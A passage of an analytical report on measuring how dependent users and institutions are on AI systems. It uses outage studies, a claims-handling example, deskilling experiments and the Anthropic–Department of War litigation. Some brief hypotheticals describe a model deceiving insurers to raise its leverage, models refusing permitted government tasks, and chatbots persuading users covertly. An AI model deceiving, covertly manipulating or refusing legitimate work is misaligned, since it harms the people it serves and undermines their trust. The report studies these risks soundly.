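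Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) examines small investors' trades in 2,340 companies during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with American trading hours. It compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same interval on the previous five trading days, which controls for the usual variation in trading over the day. During the outages, trading volume fell by 5.6 per cent and the number of trades by 6.3 per cent.

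These results suggest that many investors used ChatGPT and did not fully replace it during an outage. They do not show that the investors lost anything, because someone who skips a bad trade is better off. By contrast, an insurer that leaves a claim unhandled causes $50 of harm.

The effect on everyone else is also disputed. Xiaoxue He found that share prices swung about 9 per cent less during outages and that trading became slightly cheaper. The proposed explanation is that ChatGPT gives many small investors similar ideas, so they overreact together. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that trading with AI helps share prices reflect companies' real value in the long run. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* also finds that prices absorb information more slowly during outages. In its model, AI at first makes prices more accurate but helps less as more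 people use it and make the same mistakes, which could reconcile these results. Measuring dependence therefore requires putting a value on a fall in activity, and that value may differ between users and other people.

Cheng told Lee that fear of a market shutdown caused by one AI tool's outage is "unwarranted" because large institutions use several tools. That is reasonable if the other tools are working, but the overlapping outages of September 2026 show that they may not be. A study by Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic is better suited to measuring how much a second AI system protects users. As LeCompte (2026) describes it in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, the study uses records for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from 2023 to 2025 and distinguishes severe outages at one provider from outages at several, so the two can be compared.

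### Where users go

Total output does not show which substitutes people chose. The most detailed evidence on that comes from social media rather than AI. On 4 October 2021, a faulty maintenance command at Facebook (now Meta) took its Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp services offline worldwide for about six hours. In *User Behavior in Digital Markets*, Valet (2026) presents a study, conducted with Dominik Rehse, of about 14,000 people in the United States and Spain who had agreed to let research firms record their app and website use.

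For every minute that Spanish users lost on Meta's services, they spent about 0.63 more minutes on other services and 0.37 more minutes away from their devices. Americans spent 1.3 fewer minutes on their devices for every minute they lost, so they also used other services less, which market shares would not have revealed. Valet suggests that Meta's notifications are often what bring people to their phones.

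Users who already knew an alternative were far more likely to switch. In the United States, people who had used a rival social media service in the previous four weeks moved about 0.08 minutes to such services for each minute they lost, compared with 0.005 for everyone else. Familiarity probably makes switching easier, though people who already used a rival may also have liked it more.

Americans also took time to switch. In the first three hours they spent less time on the other leading services combined, and they spent more only in the next three. A two-hour outage would have suggested that these services were not substitutes for Meta's.

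Some of the change lasted. Over the following four weeks, Meta's share of device time fell among its heaviest users relative to its lightest, by 2.6 percentage points in the United States and 2.9 in Spain, and this relative decline was still growing in the fourth week. Part of it may be due to Frances Haugen, a former employee, who testified against the company in the US Senate the day after the outage. Still, it seems a supplier's failure can reduce dependence on it by making people try alternatives.

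The nearest equivalent for AI is much smaller. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to stop using language models for four working days. The participants kept diaries and then gave interviews. They turned to search engines and other people, accepted rougher writing, worked longer hours or put tasks off. Several avoided asking people for help because they feared being a burden, although two found people more helpful than AI. Some understood their work better and felt prouder of it.

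Ten people are too few to show how common any of these responses is, but their diaries reveal difficulties that other data would miss. A count of emails would not show that one was written in clumsy English, and a record of a colleague's help would not show that asking for it was awkward. Online discussions can also reveal such reactions. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026) describes frustration, anxiety and jokes on Reddit during a ChatGPT outage in December 2024, but people who barely noticed the outage had little reason to post.

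### How the evidence can mislead

Most of these studies measure the loss of a single product while other AI systems, or at least other software, remained available.

| Study | What people lost | For how long | What they could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonabi and colleagues; Kreitmeir and Raschky | ChatGPT | Four weeks | Search engines, coding software, other people |
| Hua | Claude Fable 5 | 19 days | Other Claude models and rival systems |
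| Cheng and colleagues; He | ChatGPT | Part of a day | Other AI systems, ordinary research |
| Valet | Meta's services | About six hours | All other apps and websites |
| Oh and colleagues | All language models | Four working days | Search engines, other people |

Only the diary study comes close to measuring dependence on AI as a whole. In the claims example, losing system A alone costs $16,500 a day but losing all three systems costs $41,000, so studies of single products could miss most of what people would lose without any AI.

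Short outages understate the loss when people can postpone their work. Suppose claims arrive evenly through the day and can wait until midnight, and system A fails for the first six hours. It misses 150 claims. B and C can take 100 of them over the whole day, and A has room for another 75 in the remaining 18 hours. Insurers handle every claim by midnight at the usual price, so the measured loss is zero. A failure lasting the whole day would cost $16,500.

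Postponed work can also distort the figures after access returns. Bonabi and colleagues found that Italian programmers reviewed and discussed other people's code 9.6 per cent more after the ban than before it, and attributed the increase to time that ChatGPT saved. But the programmers already had ChatGPT before the ban, so some of the increase may be work they had put off during it.

A short outage can understate the cost of a slightly longer one, but it can also overstate the daily cost of a permanent withdrawal, because nobody has time to adapt. If insurers could train enough people to handle 500 claims a day, losing A would cost $4,500 a day instead of $16,500. If B and C could expand by 500 claims a day at their current prices, losing A would eventually cost nothing.

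A ban doesn't necessarily stop people from using AI. Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative evidence that Italians got round the ban with virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Bonabi and colleagues' results were similar when they looked only at the first week, before many people would have found a way round the ban. They also checked whether programmers had switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, by comparing projects in languages it supported with projects in languages it did not. The ban's effects were similar in both groups, which suggests that few had switched.

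Average effects include people who never used the system. If a quarter of Italian programmers used ChatGPT before the ban and a fifth of those got round it, only 20 per cent of programmers lost access. If nobody else changed their behaviour, an average fall of 6.4 per cent would mean that those who lost access produced 32 per cent less. The average is the right figure for a country's total loss, but it greatly understates how much individual users depended on ChatGPT.

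Volunteers differ from ordinary users in ways that can bias a study in either direction. Oh and colleagues chose people who relied heavily on language models, which should make the loss look larger. But one participant said she would not have joined if she had needed to complete a coding assignment that week, because she did not think she could do it without ChatGPT. If people avoid taking part when they need AI most, a study will miss the largest losses. The programmers in Hua's study had tried Fable 5 within three days of its release, so they were probably quicker than most to change tools.

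### Whether AI use wears away the fallback

Measures of market power usually take substitutes as given. Buying bread from one bakery may drive another out of business, but it does not make the other bakery worse at baking. If the main substitute for AI is the user's own skill, however, using AI may make that substitute worse, because the user may stop practising.

In the claims example, suppose that people can now handle only 50 claims a day instead of 200. If A withdraws, B and C still take 100 of its 600 claims, but people take 50 and 450 go unhandled. The loss is

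50 × $9 + 450 × $49 = $22,500 a day

compared with $16,500 before. Each claim that people can no longer take adds $40, the difference between $50 of harm and a $10 fee. The loss from B's withdrawal rises even faster in proportion, from $1,350 to $5,350. Meanwhile the three systems' prices, their market shares and the HHI stay exactly the same.

Losing expected help may do damage even before skills fade. In a 2026 experiment, 71 American undergraduates took timed tests of reasoning and writing. Some had ChatGPT throughout, some never had it, and some expected to have it but lost it to a staged technical fault. In preliminary results, students who lost it wrote less and took longer than those who had never expected it. Afterwards, they were also more likely to replace their own answers with wrong ones from a supposedly advanced AI model. The result needs repeating because each group had so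 few students. If it holds up, it is another reason not to compare users with people who never had AI. It also suggests that users might be least careful with the system they turn to after an outage.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiments on unaided performance. In one of them, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and only some of the people had GPT-5 available. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set everyone three more problems. Those who had lost the AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while those who had never had it solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

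That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with GPT-5 could pass this test by copying its answers. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, the researchers instead tested everyone's ability beforehand. The gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment found a similar pattern in reading comprehension.

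How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect motivation. But Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bastani and co-authors in which school pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 scored lower when they later worked unaided, and a version designed to guide pupils did less harm.

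Other evidence points to gains. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants had to find the root cause of a problem, some of them with an AI assistant. Everyone then answered follow-up questions without it. Participants with less education did modestly better if they had used AI earlier, and neither education group did worse. However, the questions were about the task they had just completed, so those who had used AI may have remembered what it told them. According to the paper, this is not evidence of lasting skill.

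Italy's ChatGPT ban provides another hint that AI can help people learn. Programmers took up 8.4 per cent fewer new programming languages during the ban, though the estimate is only weakly significant. People who use a new language with ChatGPT's help may not be able to use it alone, but they have at least started to learn it.

These results can be partly reconciled, because people can learn from an AI system's explanations and still lose practice when it does the work for them. The losses in the fraction experiments appeared after sessions of 10 to 15 minutes, too short for anyone to forget how to do fractions. Reduced effort is a more likely cause, particularly since payment did not depend on correct answers. A claims handler whose job was at stake might try harder.

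For a rough sense of scale, suppose claims handlers' performance fell by the same proportion as that of people in the second fraction experiment. They could then handle about 184 claims a day instead of 200, and the loss from A's withdrawal would rise by about $600, much less than the $6,000 increase in the example. But years of disuse could do far more damage than 15 minutes, and an industry can lose its human capacity even if no individual's skills decline, as when A's price cut led the handlers to find other work.

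### A design for planned withdrawals

Planned withdrawals could avoid many of these problems. The design below is constructed here, using a large insurer as an example.

The insurer would randomly assign its claims teams to lose AI for an hour, a day, a week or a month, or to keep it. Some teams would lose only one system, while others would lose all AI. Comparing them would show how much having other AI systems protects a team that loses one. Half of the affected teams would get a week's notice and half would get none, to test how much preparation helps. If teams could refuse to take part, the insurer should record which teams refused and how much they normally used AI.

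For every task, the insurer would record whether the team moved it to another AI system, older software or a person, postponed it or dropped it. Reviewers who did not know which teams had AI would judge the quality of the decisions. Measurement would continue after AI returned, until the affected teams had cleared their backlog and were performing like the others. The loss from a withdrawal is then

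loss = value of output lost + extra costs

with both terms measured against the teams that kept AI, and added up over the withdrawal and the recovery.

Suppose a team normally produces work worth $1,000 a day, but produces only $600 on a day without AI. It catches up by producing $1,150 on each of the next two days, and spends an extra $50 in total on overtime. The total loss is $400 − $300 + $50, or $150. Measuring only until AI returned would put the loss at $400 or more. If a working week without AI cost much more than five times as much as one day, that would suggest that teams were running out of ways to postpone work. If the daily loss fell during a month without AI, they would probably be adapting.

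Such a trial has to be fairly large to detect a small fall in output. If output typically varies by 20 per cent between teams, the insurer would need about 250 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5 per cent fall. About 16 in each group would be enough to detect a 20 per cent fall. Comparing each team with its own past output would reduce these numbers, since some teams are consistently more productive than others.

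Even a large trial at one insurer would leave out competition from other insurers for B and C's spare capacity. To include it, a regulator could ask several insurers to withdraw the same system on the same day. A cheaper approach would be to limit the affected teams to the spare capacity that would remain for them if every insurer needed it at once.

The insurer could repeat the trial each year to see whether teams were getting worse at working without AI. If teams without AI completed 80 per cent of their usual work one year and 60 per cent the next, with similar staff and claims, their dependence would have grown even if nothing had changed in the market. The insurer could also choose some teams at random to work without AI for one day a month. It could then compare their results in the annual trial with those of the other teams to measure how much the practice helped.

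Some work is too urgent to deliberately withdraw AI from it. An insurer could instead give its staff copies of old claims to handle without AI, and compare their speed and decisions with the original records. This would show whether staff could still do the job, and no policyholder's repairs would be delayed.

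## Market assumptions that AI systems do not meet

Economists developed measures of market power for firms that control what they sell, want profit and can refuse to serve a customer. None of this is certain to be true of an AI system. The measures also take customers' preferences as given, although an AI system can change what its users want.

### Who can change or stop the service

A bakery's owner sets its prices and decides whether it opens, so any power the bakery has over its customers belongs to the owner. With an AI system, several organisations share these decisions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual chain: a developer trains the model, one or more deployers adapt it to particular uses, typically on a cloud company's computers, and users put it to work. Nobody in the chain has complete information about how the system works. One organisation may also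 fill several roles, as Cen and colleagues note of OpenAI, which does research, supplies models and runs a chatbot.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that cloud hosts have a firmer hold on customers than model developers do, even though the developer's name is on the product. Customers can switch their software from one model to another fairly easily, but moving huge amounts of data between clouds is slow and expensive. Some hosts have also spent years getting permission to handle classified work.

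One test, constructed for this report, is to ask who can change or stop the service, and against whose wishes. For GPT-4o, the answer is fairly clear: OpenAI could, against the wishes of some users. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the model in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after protests. The company announced that it would withdraw the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were protesting again.

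OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *Who's in Charge?* cites a figure of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025, so that could still have been several hundred thousand people. The first reversal showed that these users could influence the decision, but OpenAI still made it.

The answer is different for the version of Claude used by the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), which wanted to be free to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, so the government designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely in Anthropic's favour. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down"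 a model once it was running on the department's systems. Anthropic also could not see the department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy.

The government, by contrast, could stop using Claude without Anthropic's consent, and several agencies cut off access within days. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" as it was disabling the service, though this information would have been more useful to them beforehand.

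Anthropic's power over a customer also depends on the period considered. Claude models cannot be updated like ordinary software, so Anthropic regains influence when a customer needs a new one. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas saying at a hearing that everyone knew the department would need a newer model three months later. Anthropic may therefore have had a good deal of power over the replacement, even though it had almost none over the copy in use.

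In the claims example, the test might give these answers for system A.

| Party | What it can do | Who could prevent or undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Replace the model or end the service | A court, if the contract forbids it |
| Cloud host | Switch off the computers | The developer, by moving to another host |
| One insurer | Stop sending its own claims to A | Nobody |
| The model | Decide claims in ways nobody intended | Insurers, if they notice, or the developer |

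The insurers would lose $16,500 a day without A, no matter who stopped it. An analyst can therefore measure dependence first and then work out who could exploit it. This is a good reply to the complaint that market measures attribute power to the wrong party.

The second step still takes some care because the host and the developer could each cause the full daily loss, and adding the two figures would count the same claims twice. If the developer could move to another host in two days, the original host could cause a total loss of at most $33,000, while the developer's own refusal could last much longer.

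The model itself would hold the power only if its behaviour persisted against the wishes of everyone who was supposed to control it. A model that wrongly refuses claims because nobody has bothered to retrain it does not meet that condition. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may one day effectively own themselves, and then the power might have no other holder.

### What an AI system stands to lose

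A high price is evidence of market power because firms want profit. Even a firm that sells below cost usually hopes to make money later. An AI system need not want money, or anything else its users can give it.

This causes the most trouble for measures that compare both sides' losses. Bhattathiripad and Veetil's formula gave an asymmetry of 0.99 in the claims example, but only because we used the $120 a day that A's owner would lose. If the system decided to withdraw, we would have to use the system's own loss instead. If that were zero, the asymmetry would be exactly 1 whether the insurers lost $16,500 or $1. If the system preferred to stop, and we somehow valued its gain at $500, the asymmetry would be 17,000/16,000, or 1.06, which is above the supposed maximum of 1. If it cared only about completing claims, its loss would be 600 claims, which cannot be subtracted from dollars.

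One of Emerson's four remedies for dependence is to give the stronger side a bigger stake in the relationship. This remedy is unavailable if an AI system has no goals that depend on its users. Customers can threaten a company with a boycott, but that threat would not influence a system whose behavior does not depend on revenue.

However, some measures do not depend on the supplier's loss. Clayton and colleagues use the gap between inside and outside options, which is still $16,500 even if A wants nothing. The supplier's loss affects only whether it would carry out a threat. A system that loses nothing by withdrawing can credibly threaten to withdraw, but if it also gains nothing from users' concessions, it has no reason to make the threat.

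The companies that run today's AI systems do have revenue to lose, but money may not settle their decisions either. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude or be designated a supply chain risk. Anthropic refused, saying that dropping its limits would contradict its values. It later estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Someone comparing the two sides' financial losses would probably have predicted that Anthropic would give in.

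### Threats, refusals and faults

A storm that cuts off a town's electricity may do great damage, but it gives nobody leverage, because no concession will bring the power back. Leverage requires someone who can withhold or degrade a service and restore it if users comply. Usually, they must also be able to choose which users to cut off.

In the claims example, A would have to threaten most of its customers at once to have much leverage over any of them. If A dropped only one small insurer, that insurer could move to B or C at no cost. Even cutting off 200 claims a day would cost the insurers only $900, because people would have to handle just half of those claims.

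A company's refusal comes closest to an ordinary market threat. According to Axios, the Pentagon claimed that Anthropic might "pull the plug" because of its views on AI safety. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* also mentions fears of "an operational veto" and of restrictions hidden in the software. Anthropic denied that it could alter its tools without the military's permission.

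A model can also refuse without anyone at the company deciding it should. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which declined some of the agency's prompts. The California court found no evidence that the agency thought the restrictions were malicious, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. Such refusals affect particular tasks, but they are not a bargaining move. They would give leverage only if someone offered to lift them in return for a concession, or if the model set conditions itself.

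| Why the service stops | Can it single out users or tasks? | Would a concession restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| The company refuses | Yes | Often |
| The model refuses | Yes | Not usually |
| A fault occurs | Sometimes | No |

One could reply that these distinctions do not matter, because power is a capacity that exists whether or not anyone uses it. Emerson took this view, and a US appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, reasoned similarly in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which concerned a separate designation of Anthropic under a different law. The majority upheld the department's decision to exclude Claude. It noted that restrictions encoded in Claude had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested, and that a dispute over a military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

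*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical commentary by the technology trade association CCIA, quotes the majority as relying on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was meant for deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

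Ignoring motives makes sense when measuring how much users could lose, since an accidental refusal leaves a claim just as unhandled as a deliberate one. It makes less sense when measuring leverage, because a supplier would seem more powerful simply for having an unreliable system. Leverage also requires that the supplier can actually withdraw the system. If Anthropic could not shut down a deployed model, it could not have threatened to do so in the middle of a military operation, even if the military depended completely on Claude.

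### Influence without a threat

An adviser can change what people do without being able to deprive them of anything. Someone who follows a newspaper columnist's share tips would lose very little if the column ended, because they could easily read another columnist, but the tips may still determine where they invest their savings.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this kind of influence on 2,012 frequent readers of e-books. Each participant chose a book from a real catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Some used an ordinary search engine that moved sponsored books up the results, and others talked to one of five leading AI models.

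| How participants found a book | Share who chose a sponsored one |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warnings and labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, their quality cannot explain the difference. The effect did not differ significantly between the five models, so switching to a rival model with the same instructions would have given little protection. Fewer than one in four people in the undisclosed persuasion groups reported noticing any bias.

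The participants' later choices would also have misled an economist. When Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 in place of the book, between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. By this measure, the demand that the chatbots had created looked as genuine as any other. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, but most people who had wanted to keep theirs still did.

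An AI system can distort a measure of dependence by shaping its users' preferences. Suppose system A also advises the insurers and falsely convinces them that human handlers make mistakes costing $20 a claim. A person now seems to cost $30 a claim instead of $10. An analyst who relies on the insurers' beliefs would estimate the loss from A's withdrawal at $20,500 a day instead of $16,500, although the true loss has not changed. The insurers would also tolerate a much higher price from A before turning to people, so A would have gained power over them without removing any of their alternatives.

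People may also stop judging whether they know enough to decide. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about obscure details in films. They could always decline to answer, and some could ask an AI model whose advice was nearly always wrong. In one experiment, people who could ask the AI declined 3 per cent of the questions, compared with 44 per cent for those who could not. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76.

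Paying people for correct answers and fining them for wrong ones made them ask for advice less often and answer more accurately, but they still rarely said that they did not know. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically. These conditions were extreme because Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose questions that the model would get wrong, and some newer models answered many of them correctly. The researchers acknowledge that following good advice is usually rational. The experiments show that people may defer to an AI system even when its advice is bad and they are free to ignore it.

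Severe cases appear to be uncommon in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the severe problems, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms. A company that treated approval as a measure of quality could mistake this kind of influence for good service. The study mostly measured potential harm because it could not observe what people did afterwards, although some users expressed regret after sending messages the AI had written.

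Defenders of market measures could say that persuasion is a separate problem, and that newspapers and salespeople have always influenced demand. Competition can also help, because a second adviser may expose the first one's bias, but only if people seek a second opinion and the advisers do not share the same bias. Withdrawal measures do not detect persuasion, so analysts need to measure it separately. Salvi and colleagues' method would adapt well to this. Analysts would randomly vary what the system recommends, measure how far users' choices follow, and then count how many users change their minds once they know the recommendations were varied.

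### Dependence on a good service

Most households depend heavily on electricity, mainly because it is so useful. Clayton and colleagues note that a powerful country can increase its power either by improving what others get from trading with it or by making their alternatives worse. Both methods widen the gap between trading with the country and the alternatives, but only the first leaves the others better off.

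The same is true of A's withdrawal loss. Suppose A starts to detect fraud, which saves the insurers 50 cents on each claim it handles. Or suppose the human handlers retire. The costs below include fees and the harm from unhandled claims.

| | Insurers' daily cost with A | Insurers' daily cost without A | Withdrawal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At present | $1,000 | $17,500 | $16,500 |
| A detects fraud | $700 | $17,500 | $16,800 |
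| The human handlers retire | $1,000 | $25,500 | $24,500 |

The loss rises in both cases, but the insurers become more exposed only when the handlers retire. An analyst who published just the last column would hide this difference.

Even the full table would not show whether the supplier can exploit its position. For example, two towns might each have one electricity company. Supplying a household costs $80 a month, both companies charge $100, and households would pay up to $500 rather than go without. In one town, a regulator sets the price and requires the company to serve everyone who pays. In the other, the company can change its terms at any time. Both towns have the same Lerner index (0.20), the same HHI (10,000) and the same loss to each household without electricity ($400 a month).

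If the unregulated company raises its price to $499, its customers' withdrawal loss falls to $1, which would make them seem almost independent. This is the cellophane fallacy again, so analysts should calculate the loss at the competitive price.

An analyst has to look at the rules to distinguish the two towns before the price rises. The rules determine whether the supplier can change its terms without consent, cut someone off without notice, or attach unrelated conditions, such as a demand for personal data. They also determine whether customers can appeal to somebody who does not depend on the same supplier. A regulator that used system A to check whether A's prices were fair would offer weak protection.

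Suppliers may benefit from such rules too. In Clayton and colleagues' basic model, countries that fear coercion cut themselves off from the dominant country's financial services and build their own, which leaves every country worse off than it would be without the threat of coercion. The dominant country can do better by committing to limit its demands, because other countries then have less reason to leave. An AI company that guaranteed its prices and promised a year's notice might similarly attract more customers. Those customers' withdrawal loss could rise even as their risk of exploitation fell.

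It is harder to say whether dependence is a problem when the service is good and the terms are fair. *Who's in Charge?* argues that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation has lost a skill without being disempowered. That seems right while the satellites work. A withdrawal measure would still record that person's dependence, and it should, because any backup or legal protection has to cover what they would lose if satellite navigation were withdrawn.

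### When a score becomes a target

A measure of dependence can become misleading once people have a reason to improve their score. Suppose a regulator orders A's developer to reduce the insurers' withdrawal loss. The developer could comply by making A worse. If A's extra mistakes cost the insurers $5 a claim, they would move 100 claims to B and C and leave the other 500 with A. Their daily cost with A would rise from $1,000 to $3,500, while their cost without A would stay at $17,500. The withdrawal loss would fall from $16,500 to $14,000, even though the insurers would be $2,500 a day worse off.

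Raising A's price to just under $50 would improve the score even more. The insurers would then pay about $17,500 a day with or without A, so the withdrawal loss would be almost zero.

Concentration measures can count systems as rivals when they are rivals in name only. If A's owner sold the same model under two brands, each handling 300 claims, the HHI would fall from 4,600 to 2,800. The joint-failure index would stay at 4,600 if the two brands always failed together. System C could also help A by exaggerating its own capacity. If C said it could handle 650 claims a day instead of 150, A's residual supply index, counting only AI systems, would rise from 0.50 to 1.00, and A would no longer count as pivotal. A's owner might therefore pay to keep a weak competitor in business.

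Developers can also use dependence scores to train AI systems, but a system trained to lower users' scores might learn to give less useful help. Training on user approval might instead increase dependence. *Who's in Charge?* found that even a model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses sometimes preferred ones with more potential to disempower the user.

Regulators could prevent some of this by giving credit only for reducing the cost of being without A. Making A worse or more expensive would then earn no credit. Training enough people to handle another 100 claims a day would reduce that cost from $17,500 to $13,500 and earn full credit. Regulators would also have to check that the alternatives were real, for instance by sending copies of 650 old claims to C one morning without warning. If C could handle only 150, the test would show this by the evening.
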